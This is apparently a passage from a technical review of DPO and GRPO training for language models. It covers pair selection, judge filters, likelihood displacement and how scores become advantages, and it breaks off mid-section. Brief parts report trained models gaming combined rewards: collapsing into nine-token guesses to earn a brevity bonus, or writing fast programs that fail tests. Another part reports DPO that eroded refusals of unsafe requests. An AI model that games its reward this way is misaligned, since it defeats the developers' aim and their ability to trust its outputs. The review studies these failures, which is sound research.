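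Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of online posts. They trained a reward model to serve as the gold standard, relabelled all the pairs with it, and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with the longer summary winning in 20% to 80% of pairs depending on the set. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and clearly better on biased data, especially in a cautious version that allows for doubt about the reward model. One form of the cautious version used five reward models, each trained on data with a different preference for length, and trained a policy to improve on the reference policy even when scored by the least favourable of the five. The experiment used one small model and one kind of bias, so it supports the method mainly for cases where the pairs favour a superficial feature that the developers can guess.

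A loss that uses the size of the evaluator's score gap is also affected by errors in that gap. In the invented example, A and H have the widest gap of all 28 pairs, but the evaluator has ordered them wrongly. Distillation would give this pair its widest margin, while DPO would give it no more weight than any other pair. Whether using the gap helps depends on whether the evaluator orders pairs with wide gaps correctly more often than pairs with narrow ones. Most developers assume that it does, and train only on pairs with wide gaps while keeping the ordinary DPO loss.

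### Highest against lowest, and its limits

The usual rule takes one pair per prompt, with the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Lanchantin and colleagues used it for their WildChat prompts, and in May 2026 Jiang and colleagues still used it to build DPO pairs with Rubric-ARROW. Five samples per prompt is common. More samples widen the gap between the best and worst responses, which might make the rule work better.

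Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that it does not. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the base versions of both after some fine-tuning on conversations. They sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from each model and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. After DPO, they evaluated each policy on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares the policy's responses to 805 questions with those of a fixed rival model. They mainly report the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long responses.

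Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% before training. DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of five samples raised it to 45.2%, and using 20 samples raised it to 46.9%. With 60 samples it fell to 43.0%, and with 400 to 42.0%. The other models' win rates also fluctuated or declined as the number of samples grew, though Mistral-7B-Instruct's improved slightly at first.

To find out which part of the rule was at fault, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked those with scores closest to seven points in the prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. The seven points give 21 pairings, and they trained each of four models on each pairing, for a total of 84 policies.

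The best pairing was usually a chosen response near μ + 2σ and a rejected one near μ − 2σ. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than the usual rule with five samples and 5 points higher than the same rule with 200. Pairs with narrow gaps did badly. For example, choosing at μ + 2σ and rejecting at μ + σ gave a win rate of 34.63%. No pairing made a policy worse than it was before DPO.

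Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the same model with 400 samples per prompt. The length-controlled win rates, in per cent, were:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Near μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

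When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, rejecting a response anywhere from μ − 2σ to the mean gives nearly the same result, so the table is only weak evidence for Xiao and colleagues' claim that μ − 2σ is the right place to reject. A win rate on 805 questions has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, and the table has only one policy per cell, so differences of a point or two mean little. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop of about 7 points or more when the lowest-scoring response is rejected, or for the still larger drop when the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses are narrowest.

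### A cheaper rule, and an explanation that does not fit

To avoid sampling 200 responses per prompt just to locate μ − 2σ, Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler recipe in which the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five random samples and the chosen response is the highest-scoring of all n. With n = 5, this is the usual rule of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Raising n to 200 changes only the chosen response. All four models improved as n rose, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200 samples. With Skywork, a different reward model, results rose and then levelled off.

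The paper describes the lowest of five samples as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2σ below the mean, which is closer to μ − σ. The recipe can still work, since the table shows little difference between those two positions.

The gain is also smaller against a stronger baseline. With 400 samples, the recipe reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 42.0% for the usual rule at the same number. But Xiao and colleagues also quote an earlier result by Meng and colleagues, who got 48.2% from DPO with the usual rule and only five samples. The recipe used 80 times as many samples to beat that result by 0.9 points, or by 2.7 points without length control. For a developer with a limited budget, a few samples are enough for the rejected response, and extra samples are useful only for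 finding a better chosen one.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that rejecting the lowest-scoring response does harm because the policy overfits to pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. These pairs reach the lowest training loss of the six kinds they tracked. In an appendix, they also give a theoretical reason. They write the DPO loss as −log σ( r(y_c) − r(y_r) ), substitute the evaluator's scores for r, and argue that the learning signal fades as the gap between the two scores grows with n.

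This argument doesn't work, because the r in the DPO loss is the policy's implicit reward, and the evaluator's scores never enter it. At the first step the margin is zero for every pair, however far apart the scores are. A simpler explanation for the observed low training loss is that the worst of hundreds of samples may have an obvious fault, such as stopping midway or switching language. A policy can quickly learn to tell such a response from a good one, but doing so teaches it little about its usual faults. The results fit this explanation, since the harm comes from the rejected side while a higher-scoring chosen response keeps helping. But Xiao and colleagues did not examine the lowest-scoring responses for such faults, so it remains a guess.

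Sampling many candidates also takes compute, and some prompts need fewer than others. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) decides after each new response whether to draw another. It starts with three responses, estimates the mean and spread of the scores, and stops when the expected improvement in the best score from another sample falls below a set threshold. In a preliminary test, the method was used to collect pairs for seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems. The policy reached about the same accuracy as with a fixed 16 samples per prompt, using fewer samples on average. However, the method relies heavily on the evaluator. It stops sooner when the best score is far above the mean, so a response with an inflated score, such as A, could end the search before a better response appears.

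### Filters in two recent recipes

A selection rule always returns a pair, even for a prompt where all responses are bad or all are equally good. Filters remove those prompts. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a complete set of them. LLM-jp-4 is a family of Japanese language models whose developers used DPO and no reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. They built a separate set of pairs for each of the two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, from that model's own responses. The steps for each prompt were:

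1. Sample four responses from the fine-tuned model.
2. Have gpt-oss-120b, acting as a judge, grade each one for helpfulness from 1 to 10.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. If several tie for highest, pick one at random. If several tie for lowest, use up to two of them, which makes two pairs.
4. Keep the pair only if the top grade is above 6 and the two grades differ by at least 2.
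5. Discard the pair if one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

For safety prompts, the judge graded responses from 1 to 5, and the developers required the chosen response to score above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. The procedure produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The developers trained on the pairs for two epochs with β = 0.5.

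Requiring the best response to reach a minimum grade keeps the policy from learning to imitate a response that is merely the least bad of four. This filter suits a judge with a fixed scale, but not a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, whose scores can be shifted by an arbitrary amount for each prompt. Requiring a minimum gap between the two grades removes pairs whose order may be due to chance. This second filter would also work with a reward model if the threshold were chosen to fit the model's scale.

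The length filter addresses a bias that the other two cannot catch, because a judge that favours long responses gives them high grades and wide gaps. The loss makes this bias worse because Liu, Kawahara and colleagues sum the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response without dividing by its length. Raising every token probability by 1% therefore adds about 6 to the log probability of a 600-token response, but only about 1.5 to that of a 150-token response. When the chosen response is the longer one, training can easily widen the margin through small changes that favour long text in general.

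Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, take up to four pairs from each prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions by searching the web, so each response is a whole sequence of reasoning, searches and page visits that ends in an answer. They chose DPO partly because 50 training steps of GRPO had cost about $350 in search fees in a trial. A judge scored several attempts per question on consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. They then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and kept every pair in which the chosen attempt scored higher, however small the gap. This produced about 21,000 pairs.

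DPO on these pairs improved the model on all six benchmarks tested. The score rose from 47.6 to 51.5 on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and from 24.2 to 26.6 on a Chinese web-search benchmark. The average gain was about 2 points. These results compare the model before and after DPO, so they don't show whether four pairs per question are better than one.

For the eight invented responses, the rules give the following results:

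| Rule | Pairs (chosen, rejected) | Correctly ordered by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | (A, H) | 0 of 1 |
| Nearest to μ + 2σ against nearest to μ − 2σ | (A, H) | 0 of 1 |
| Highest of eight against lowest of five random ones | (A, H) 62.5% of the time, otherwise A with another response | Only if G is the rejected one |
| LLM-jp-4's filters, applied to (A, H) | None | – |
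| Two best against two worst | A and B or C, each with H and F or G | 2 or 3 of 4 |

The score filters in LLM-jp-4 do not catch the error in A, because A's grade of 9 is well above the cutoff of 6 and its lead of 6 points is three times the required gap. The length filter removes the pair because one response has 600 tokens, four times the other's 150. This is partly luck, since an equally wrong response of 200 tokens would have passed all the filters.

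Pairing two chosen responses with two rejected ones makes the data less dependent on any one score. B and C are better than F, G and H, so two of the four pairs are certain to be correct. But the other two pairs contain A, so its bad score affects half of the training data from this prompt. Since the loss doesn't depend on the size of the score gap, a mislabelled pair initially has the same weight in the policy update as a correct one.

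### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can make the chosen response less likely even when the pair is labelled correctly. The loss falls whenever the margin between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grows, and this margin can grow while both probabilities shrink. Suppose the log probability of the chosen response goes from −100 to −110 and that of the rejected response from −105 to −135. The margin grows from 5 to 25, so the loss falls, but the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Because all probabilities must add up to one, other responses become more likely, and those responses may not appear in any pair.

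Displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one. To see where it goes, Razin and colleagues tested DPO in its simplest case, where a model reads one statement and says with a single token whether it agrees. Each training run used only one prompt and one pair of tokens, and they averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell at worst from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went mostly to other spellings such as "yes", which mean the same thing. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes", the opposite answer. Displacement occurred in these tests without limited model capacity, long responses or many training examples, which earlier work had blamed for it.

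The cause is how a language model computes its probabilities. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and has one fixed-length vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the hidden state, then converts the scores to probabilities. A DPO step pushes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards some other token's vector.

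A made-up example with one-number vectors shows how. The number measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference between them is −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, so the update moves the hidden state by 0.5 towards agreement. The score of "No" falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, so "No" rises by 0.25 relative to "Never", as the loss requires. But the score of "Yes" also rises by 0.5.

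For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the same idea. They add up the model's hidden states over all the tokens of each response, which gives one vector h_c for the chosen response and one vector h_r for the rejected response, and compute

CHES = h_c · h_r − ‖h_c‖²

where CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. A high value means that the two responses look alike to that particular model. The derivation treats hidden states as if training could change each one freely, which is a simplification, but the measure did identify the pairs that caused the most displacement in two common preference datasets. Other measures, based on shared tokens or on hidden states in other ways, did not.

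In their most serious case, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability away from the preferred refusals and towards harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES values before training prevented this, and worked better than a common alternative, adding a loss term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

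Fisch and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical result. In their simplified setting, some policies that minimise the DPO loss give almost no probability to any chosen response and place nearly all probability on text outside the training set. In their toy model, which ignores word order, DPO moves probability towards sequences that repeat whichever token most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one, and the chosen response loses probability faster when the two are similar. Their distillation loss limits the problem by giving each margin a finite target, but like DPO it contains only the difference between two responses, so with a limited set of pairs both probabilities could still fall together. The cautious version of the loss adds a penalty that becomes large when the policy gives almost no probability to a response that the reference would often generate, which protects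 chosen responses sampled from the reference more directly.

The newer recipes do not filter for similarity. LLM-jp-4 filters by grades and length, and OffSeeker filters only by the order of the scores. A minimum score gap does not replace a similarity filter, because two solutions to a math problem can differ only by one wrong digit and still receive grades at opposite ends of the scale.

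## Turning scores into rewards for GRPO

GRPO uses the scores themselves as rewards, so the differences between them affect how far the policy moves, whereas DPO uses only the order of two scores. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores in each prompt's group, so a one-point difference can produce a large update for one prompt and a small update for another.

### From scores to advantages

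A training step starts with a prompt x. The current policy samples a group of n responses, y₁ to yₙ, and the evaluator gives them scores r₁ to rₙ. GRPO converts each score r_i into an advantage A_i by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

The eight invented responses have a mean score of 6. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 22, so the standard deviation is √(22/8), or about 1.66.

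| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.81 |
| B, C | 7 | +1 | +0.60 |
| D, E | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| F, G | 5 | −1 | −0.60 |
| H | 3 | −3 | −1.81 |

Without the subtraction, all eight scores would be positive, and the update would push up the probability of every response, including H. Because a policy's probabilities always add up to one, pushing up every sampled response by the same amount has no effect on average, as Shen and colleagues prove. It only adds noise that depends on which responses the policy happened to sample. Subtracting the same number from every score therefore reduces the noise and leaves the average update unchanged. The group's mean is not quite a fixed number, since it includes the response's own score. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that, for a simplified policy and without the division by the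 standard deviation, including that score multiplies the average update by (n − 1)/n, or 7/8 here, and does not change its direction.

### From advantages to an update

GRPO then makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely. Let π_old be the policy that sampled the group and π the policy that the update is changing. For token t of response i, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is

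ρ_{i,t} = π( y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t} ) / π_old( y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t} )

where y_{i,<t} stands for the tokens before it. In its original form, GRPO maximises the average over the n responses of

(1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} A_i , clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β k_{i,t} ]

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. The strength of the KL penalty is β, and k_{i,t} estimates the divergence from the reference policy at token t of response i.

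Suppose ε is 0.2. Once a token in response A becomes 1.2 times as likely as before, the first term stops growing and the token no longer contributes to the update through its advantage. For a token in H, the same happens when the ratio falls below 0.8. If the token in A had instead become less likely, the minimum would keep the unclipped value, and the update would still push to raise its probability. Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per group, as in the original GRPO experiments, because π then equals π_old and every ratio is 1.

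To compute k, let u be the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under π. Then

k = u − log u − 1

k is zero when the policy and the reference give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, k is about 0.19. The average of k over tokens sampled from the policy equals the KL divergence. The original experiments set β to 0.04, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty. Earlier training with PPO usually subtracted the penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, so the advantages depend only on the evaluator's scores.

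When the evaluator gives one score per response, every token gets the same advantage, so GRPO also lowers the probability of a correct opening if the whole response scored badly. An evaluator that scores each reasoning step can assign credit more finely. DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, tested a version that standardises the step scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have standardised scores of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2, tokens in the first step get −0.3, those in the second get −0.8 and those in the third get 0.2. A good first step can therefore still have a negative advantage when it leads to a bad second one.

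### Eight responses instead of two

The usual DPO rule keeps A and H from the same eight responses and discards the rest. GRPO also updates the policy on B, C, F and G. D and E score exactly the mean, so GRPO makes no update on them, but their scores are still used to compute the mean and the standard deviation. Each response's advantage is proportional to its score's distance from the mean, so A's advantage is three times B's.

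A loss on pairs of responses can weight the comparisons differently than GRPO does, but it cannot add evidence about which response is better, because the pairs contain nothing that the scores do not. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) argues that GRPO still wastes information, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the group size while GRPO computes only one advantage per response. The invented group has 25 untied pairs and eight advantages, but the advantages already combine the score differences between pairs. For example, A's distance from the mean is its average lead over all eight responses, counting itself: (0 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 6) / 8 = 3.

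Yari and Koto's method adds such a loss to GRPO. It applies a DPO-style loss, with log probabilities divided by response length, to every pair in the group whose scores differ by more than a set margin. With a margin of 1.5, the invented group would supply 17 pairs, and H would be the rejected response in seven of them. The method therefore pushes down the probability of low-scoring responses more strongly than one advantage can, and the added loss excludes near ties.

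They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics and compared the method with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on test questions from the same dataset. It rose on every other mathematics test, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a large set of olympiad problems and by more on small sets. On the 2025 AIME, a school competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 4.2% to 5.8%, or about four more correct answers in 240 attempts. The fact that accuracy rose on all of these other tests is better evidence than any single gain. Most of the reward came from checking answers, so the experiment does not show how the extra loss behaves when all the pairs come from a learned evaluator.

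### Small differences, full-sized updates

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Suppose another prompt has eight responses with the same pattern of scores, but all the differences are a hundred times smaller. The scores run from 6.03 to 5.97, and the standard deviation is 0.0166. The top response still has an advantage of 0.03 / 0.0166 = 1.81, and the other seven advantages are also unchanged.

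Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 6 means the higher-scoring response is almost certain to be preferred, while a gap of 0.06 means it is preferred with a probability of only 51.5%. GRPO's normalisation removes this difference. In any group of n responses whose scores are not all equal, the squared advantages add up to n, so every such group has the same total weight by this measure, however similar its responses are.

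Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does. The constant weakens the effect only when the differences are tiny. With a constant of 0.0001, the top advantage in the narrow group falls from 1.81 to 1.80. If the differences were 100 times smaller, it would fall to 1.13.

When small differences in the judge's grades are random noise, the resulting updates point in random directions and partly cancel over many groups, though they still slow training. A small but consistent preference, such as a few hundredths of a point for longer responses, does not cancel, and it can determine the whole update when responses are otherwise equally good.

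The normalisation also changes the meaning of β. Doubling every score no longer has the same effect as halving β, because the advantages stay the same. Multiplying a group's part of the objective by the standard deviation of its scores restores the score differences to their original size and multiplies the KL penalty by the same factor. A β of 0.04 therefore becomes an effective β of about 0.066 in the invented group and about 0.00066 in the narrow group. Relative to the score differences, the penalty is weakest where the scores give the least evidence that one response is better than another.

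### Accept-or-reject scores

Many evaluators give only two scores, 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. If the evaluator accepts a share q of the group, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). An accepted response then has the advantage

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √( (1 − q) / q )

and a rejected response has −√( q / (1 − q) ). For a group of eight, this gives the following values:

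| Accepted responses | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In a group of eight, an accepted response gets more than four times as much weight when it is the only one accepted as when six are accepted. This helps the policy learn quickly from a rare success on a hard problem, but a response accepted by mistake gets the same large weight. The single accepted response has an advantage of 2.65, which is the largest possible in a group of eight with any kind of score. Li and colleagues prove that no advantage in a group of n responses can exceed √(n − 1), which is 7.9 for a group of 64.

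Turning graded scores into yes/no scores changes the advantage each response gets. If the evaluator accepted every invented response that scored 7 or more, A, B and C would each have an advantage of 1.29, and the other five would each have −0.77. B and C would have larger advantages than they do with graded scores, and A's would no longer be higher than theirs. D would get the same penalty as H, although D scored twice as high. If the evaluator accepted only scores of 9, only A would pass, with an advantage of 2.65.

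When the scores in a group take only two values, the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages. A group in which one response scores 0.6 and seven score 0.5 gives the same advantages as a group in which one scores 1 and seven score 0.

### When all scores are the same

If all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group affects training only through the KL penalty. This happens often when an evaluator accepts nearly everything. If each response passes with a probability of 95%, all eight pass in 66% of groups. Generating and scoring those responses still uses compute.

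Han and colleagues ran into this problem with a judge. Their method, TraceLift, trains a planner, a model that writes out reasoning for a coding or mathematics problem. A second model, the executor, stays fixed. It reads the reasoning and writes the program or the answer, which an automatic checker marks. The planner's reward is

reward = 0.5 · X + 0.5 · s · u

where X is 1 if the executor's result passes the check and 0 if it fails, and s is an evaluator's score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, estimated from three attempts each way.

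Suppose that the evaluator gives every piece of reasoning for a problem the same score c. Write p_i for the executor's success rate with reasoning i, and p₀ for its success rate with none. The average reward for reasoning i is then

0.5 · p_i + 0.5 · c · (p_i − p₀) = 0.5 · (1 + c) · p_i − 0.5 · c · p₀

The last term is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor 0.5 (1 + c) is also the same for the whole group, so it can change the scale of the rewards but not their order. The evaluator's score therefore doesn't affect which reasoning GRPO prefers. If the reward added the score instead of multiplying it by the uplift, a constant score would disappear completely.

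This is roughly what happened when Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, with a rubric in its prompt. Of 600 scores logged during training, 573 were exactly 1.0. After training with this judge, the planner and executor together solved 51.5% of the coding problems, close to the 52.3% they solved when the checker supplied the whole reward. They solved 54.9% with a reward model that Han and colleagues had trained for the task.

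That reward model was trained on groups of one good piece of reasoning and several damaged copies for the same problem, which resembles the comparison GRPO makes. On held-out mathematics problems, it gave the good reasoning an average score of 0.93 and the damaged copies 0.27. Another language model had inserted the errors in those copies, so the gap may be smaller for mistakes a planner makes on its own. Even a capable judge with a rubric is not enough for GRPO if it gives nearly every response full marks.

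A judge that gives nearly every response the same score can also cause large updates. If seven responses score 1.0 and one scores 0.9, the lower one has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. With such a judge, many groups produce no update, and in a few, one small deduction has the largest possible effect.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, a variant that Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, drops the division and uses the distance from the mean as the advantage:

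A_i = r_i − mean(r)

The eight invented responses then have advantages from +3 to −3, and those in the narrow group from +0.03 to −0.03. The nearly saturated judge's deduction of 0.1 gives an advantage of about −0.09. Small score differences produce small updates, and over many samples the update follows the gradient of the average score.

This makes the scale of the scores important again. Doubling every score doubles the advantages, so a developer who changes the evaluator may also need to change the learning rate and β. Scores from reward models have no fixed upper limit, so without the division the advantages have none either. If the evaluator gave A a score of 90 instead of 9, the group's mean would rise to 16.1. Ordinary GRPO would give A an advantage of 2.64 and B one of −0.33. Dr. GRPO would give A 73.9 and B −9.1. In both cases, the extreme score makes training suppress B, a good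 response, but the division limits the size of the advantages. Developers who leave it out can limit the scores instead, but they then have to choose the limits.

The change has a smaller effect with accept-or-reject scores, because their spread cannot vary as much. An accepted response has an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only one accepted out of eight, and 0.25 if six are accepted. Rare successes still count for more, but by a factor of 3.5 instead of 4.6.

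### Response length

The original objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so long responses get a smaller update per token. A is four times as long as H and their advantages are equal in size, so each token in H gets four times as much weight as each token in A. Yari and Koto point out that this favours short responses when advantages are positive. When advantages are negative, it favours long responses, because they spread the penalty over more tokens. A policy that cannot produce a good response can therefore reduce the penalty per token by writing a longer bad one.

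Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the response's own length. DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a token-level loss, which sums all the tokens' contributions and divides by the total number of tokens. Both changes give a token in A and a token in H the same weight, apart from the sign. Length no longer dilutes the penalty for a bad response, but it now increases a response's total influence. A counts four times as much as H because it has four times as many tokens. If the evaluator overrates long responses, a token-level loss gives those errors more weight than the original objective would.

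A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the gradient of the average score contains a sum over all the response's tokens, without dividing by its length. Dividing this sum by the same constant for every response changes only the gradient's size. Dividing by each response's own length can also change the gradient's direction, although it prevents a few very long responses from dominating a batch.

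### Filtering groups

DAPO also discards every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Each batch then contains only groups that can produce an update, which makes the size of the updates steadier. This requires extra sampling and scoring. With a pass rate of 95% and groups of eight, DAPO would have to sample about three groups for every one it keeps. The filter also shifts training towards prompts of middling difficulty, since groups from very easy or very hard prompts are rarely kept.

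This filter removes few groups when a learned evaluator gives continuous scores, because exact ties are rare. The narrow group from 6.03 to 5.97 would pass. A developer could require a minimum standard deviation instead, but a threshold that is too high would also remove groups with small but real differences. The margin in Yari and Koto's method has the same problem with pairs, although ordinary GRPO still uses the responses that the margin excludes.

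Filtering skips updates on uninformative groups, and not dividing by the standard deviation makes updates on those groups smaller. None of these changes adds information to the scores, so ranking responses that the evaluator now scores alike requires a more discriminating evaluator.

### Several scores in one reward

Developers often want more than one quality from a response, such as correctness and brevity, so they score each quality and add the scores. Each score's influence then depends on both its weight and how much it varies within the group, as with the rubric criteria that Fan and colleagues studied.

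Suppose a developer adds a bonus for responses under 200 tokens, and only H in the invented group is short enough to get it. The next table shows how H's advantage changes with the size of the bonus and the spread of the original scores.

| Group | Bonus for H | H's total score | H's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, 3 to 9 | 0 | 3 | −1.81 |
| Original scores, 3 to 9 | 1 | 4 | −1.46 |
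| Original scores, 3 to 9 | 10 | 13 | +2.31 |
| Narrow scores, 5.97 to 6.03 | 1 | 6.97 | +2.64 |

Raising the bonus from 1 to 10 makes H the most strongly reinforced response. The last row shows that no fixed bonus is small in every group. A bonus of 1 has little effect when a group's quality scores differ by several points, but it almost entirely determines which responses are reinforced when the scores barely differ.

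Li and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the main score does not vary. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 0.9 and a short answer gets 0.1. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their totals are either 0 or 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of this difference, so if only one of them is short, it gets an advantage of 2.65, just as it would if the weight for brevity were 0.001. The weight matters only in groups with at least one correct answer, and hard problems produce few of those.

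To test the effect of this, they trained two Qwen3 models on hard math problems, rewarding both correct answers and responses under 200 tokens. The table shows the share of test problems solved in at least one of four attempts and the average response length.

| Reward | 1.7B model: solved | 1.7B: tokens | 4B model: solved | 4B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
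| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each score standardised separately, then added | 15.1% | 9 | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counted only if the answer is correct | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

With equal weights, both models learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens. Guessing has the higher average reward because a short guess always earns the brevity reward, while a long attempt only sometimes earns the correctness reward. Li and colleagues prove that a simplified policy ends up with the easier behaviour from any starting point, even when the harder one is initially more likely.

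The failure with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is more surprising. A long attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.9p on average, and a short guess earns at least 0.1, so the long attempt earns more whenever p is clearly above one in nine. When trained on correctness alone, both models learned to solve far more problems than that. But before training, the larger model solved only 7.6% of the test problems in four attempts, so most of its early groups probably contained no correct answer, and the updates from those groups would have depended only on brevity.

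Not dividing by the standard deviation should help here, because an advantage from brevity would then stay proportional to its weight. Li and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO's advantages, and the models still collapsed into short guesses. But that test used equal weights, so it does not show whether a small weight would be safe without the division.

Standardising the scores separately before adding them is a common way to put them on the same scale. In the table it does no better than simple addition, because it gives brevity the same weight as correctness. With learned scores it can also magnify noise, as happened when Fan and colleagues equalised the rubric criteria.

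The last row of the table uses a gate. A wrong answer gets 0, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short answer gets 1. If a group has no correct answers, all its rewards are equal and it produces no update. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the gate lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points and shortened responses by 33% and 44%. When Li and colleagues rewarded programs for speed as well as correctness, the gate again preserved accuracy, while adding the two rewards led the models to write programs that ran quickly but failed the tests.

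TraceLift's reward has a similar form. It multiplies the evaluator's score by the measured uplift, so well-written reasoning that does not help the executor gets no credit for its style. When Han and colleagues added the reward model's score to the checker's result without multiplying it by the uplift, the share of coding problems solved fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, slightly below the 52.3% for the checker alone. This result comes from one model on one set of tasks, but it agrees with Li and colleagues' result that a secondary score does less harm when it counts only alongside success on the main one.

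A gate needs a main score that deserves priority. To choose it, Li and colleagues train on each score alone for 300 steps and pick the one that moves the policy least per token, on the theory that large shifts are a sign of shortcuts. This method picked correctness in all their settings, though they acknowledge that a small shift does not guarantee a good score. Their main score was always an answer check or a set of program tests, and Han and colleagues also had a checker. On open-ended prompts, the main score would come from a learned evaluator, and the gate would then reward brevity or style in every bad response that the evaluator accepted.

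## Stored samples and fresh samples under the same evaluator

DPO usually trains on stored samples and GRPO on fresh ones. Their losses also differ, so comparing them in their usual forms cannot show which difference matters. Ivison and colleagues made a similar comparison between DPO and PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. On the same five preference datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Besides its different loss, PPO had a separate reward model and fresh samples, so the loss may have contributed little to the lead.

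The two differences can be separated because the DPO loss works on any pair, no matter when its responses were generated. In online DPO, the policy generates new responses at every update, the evaluator scores them, and the best and worst form the next pair. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the policy generates the responses, and this copy is synced with the current policy only every s updates. Setting s to 1 gives online training, and never syncing gives offline training. Iterative DPO, an older variant, samples new responses only after a full pass through the prompts.

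### Changing only the age of the samples

Lanchantin and colleagues varied s while keeping the evaluator fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 WildChat prompts for 1,500 updates, using Athene-RM-8B to score the responses. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval, using the length-controlled win rate, and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts. Two language models served as judges.

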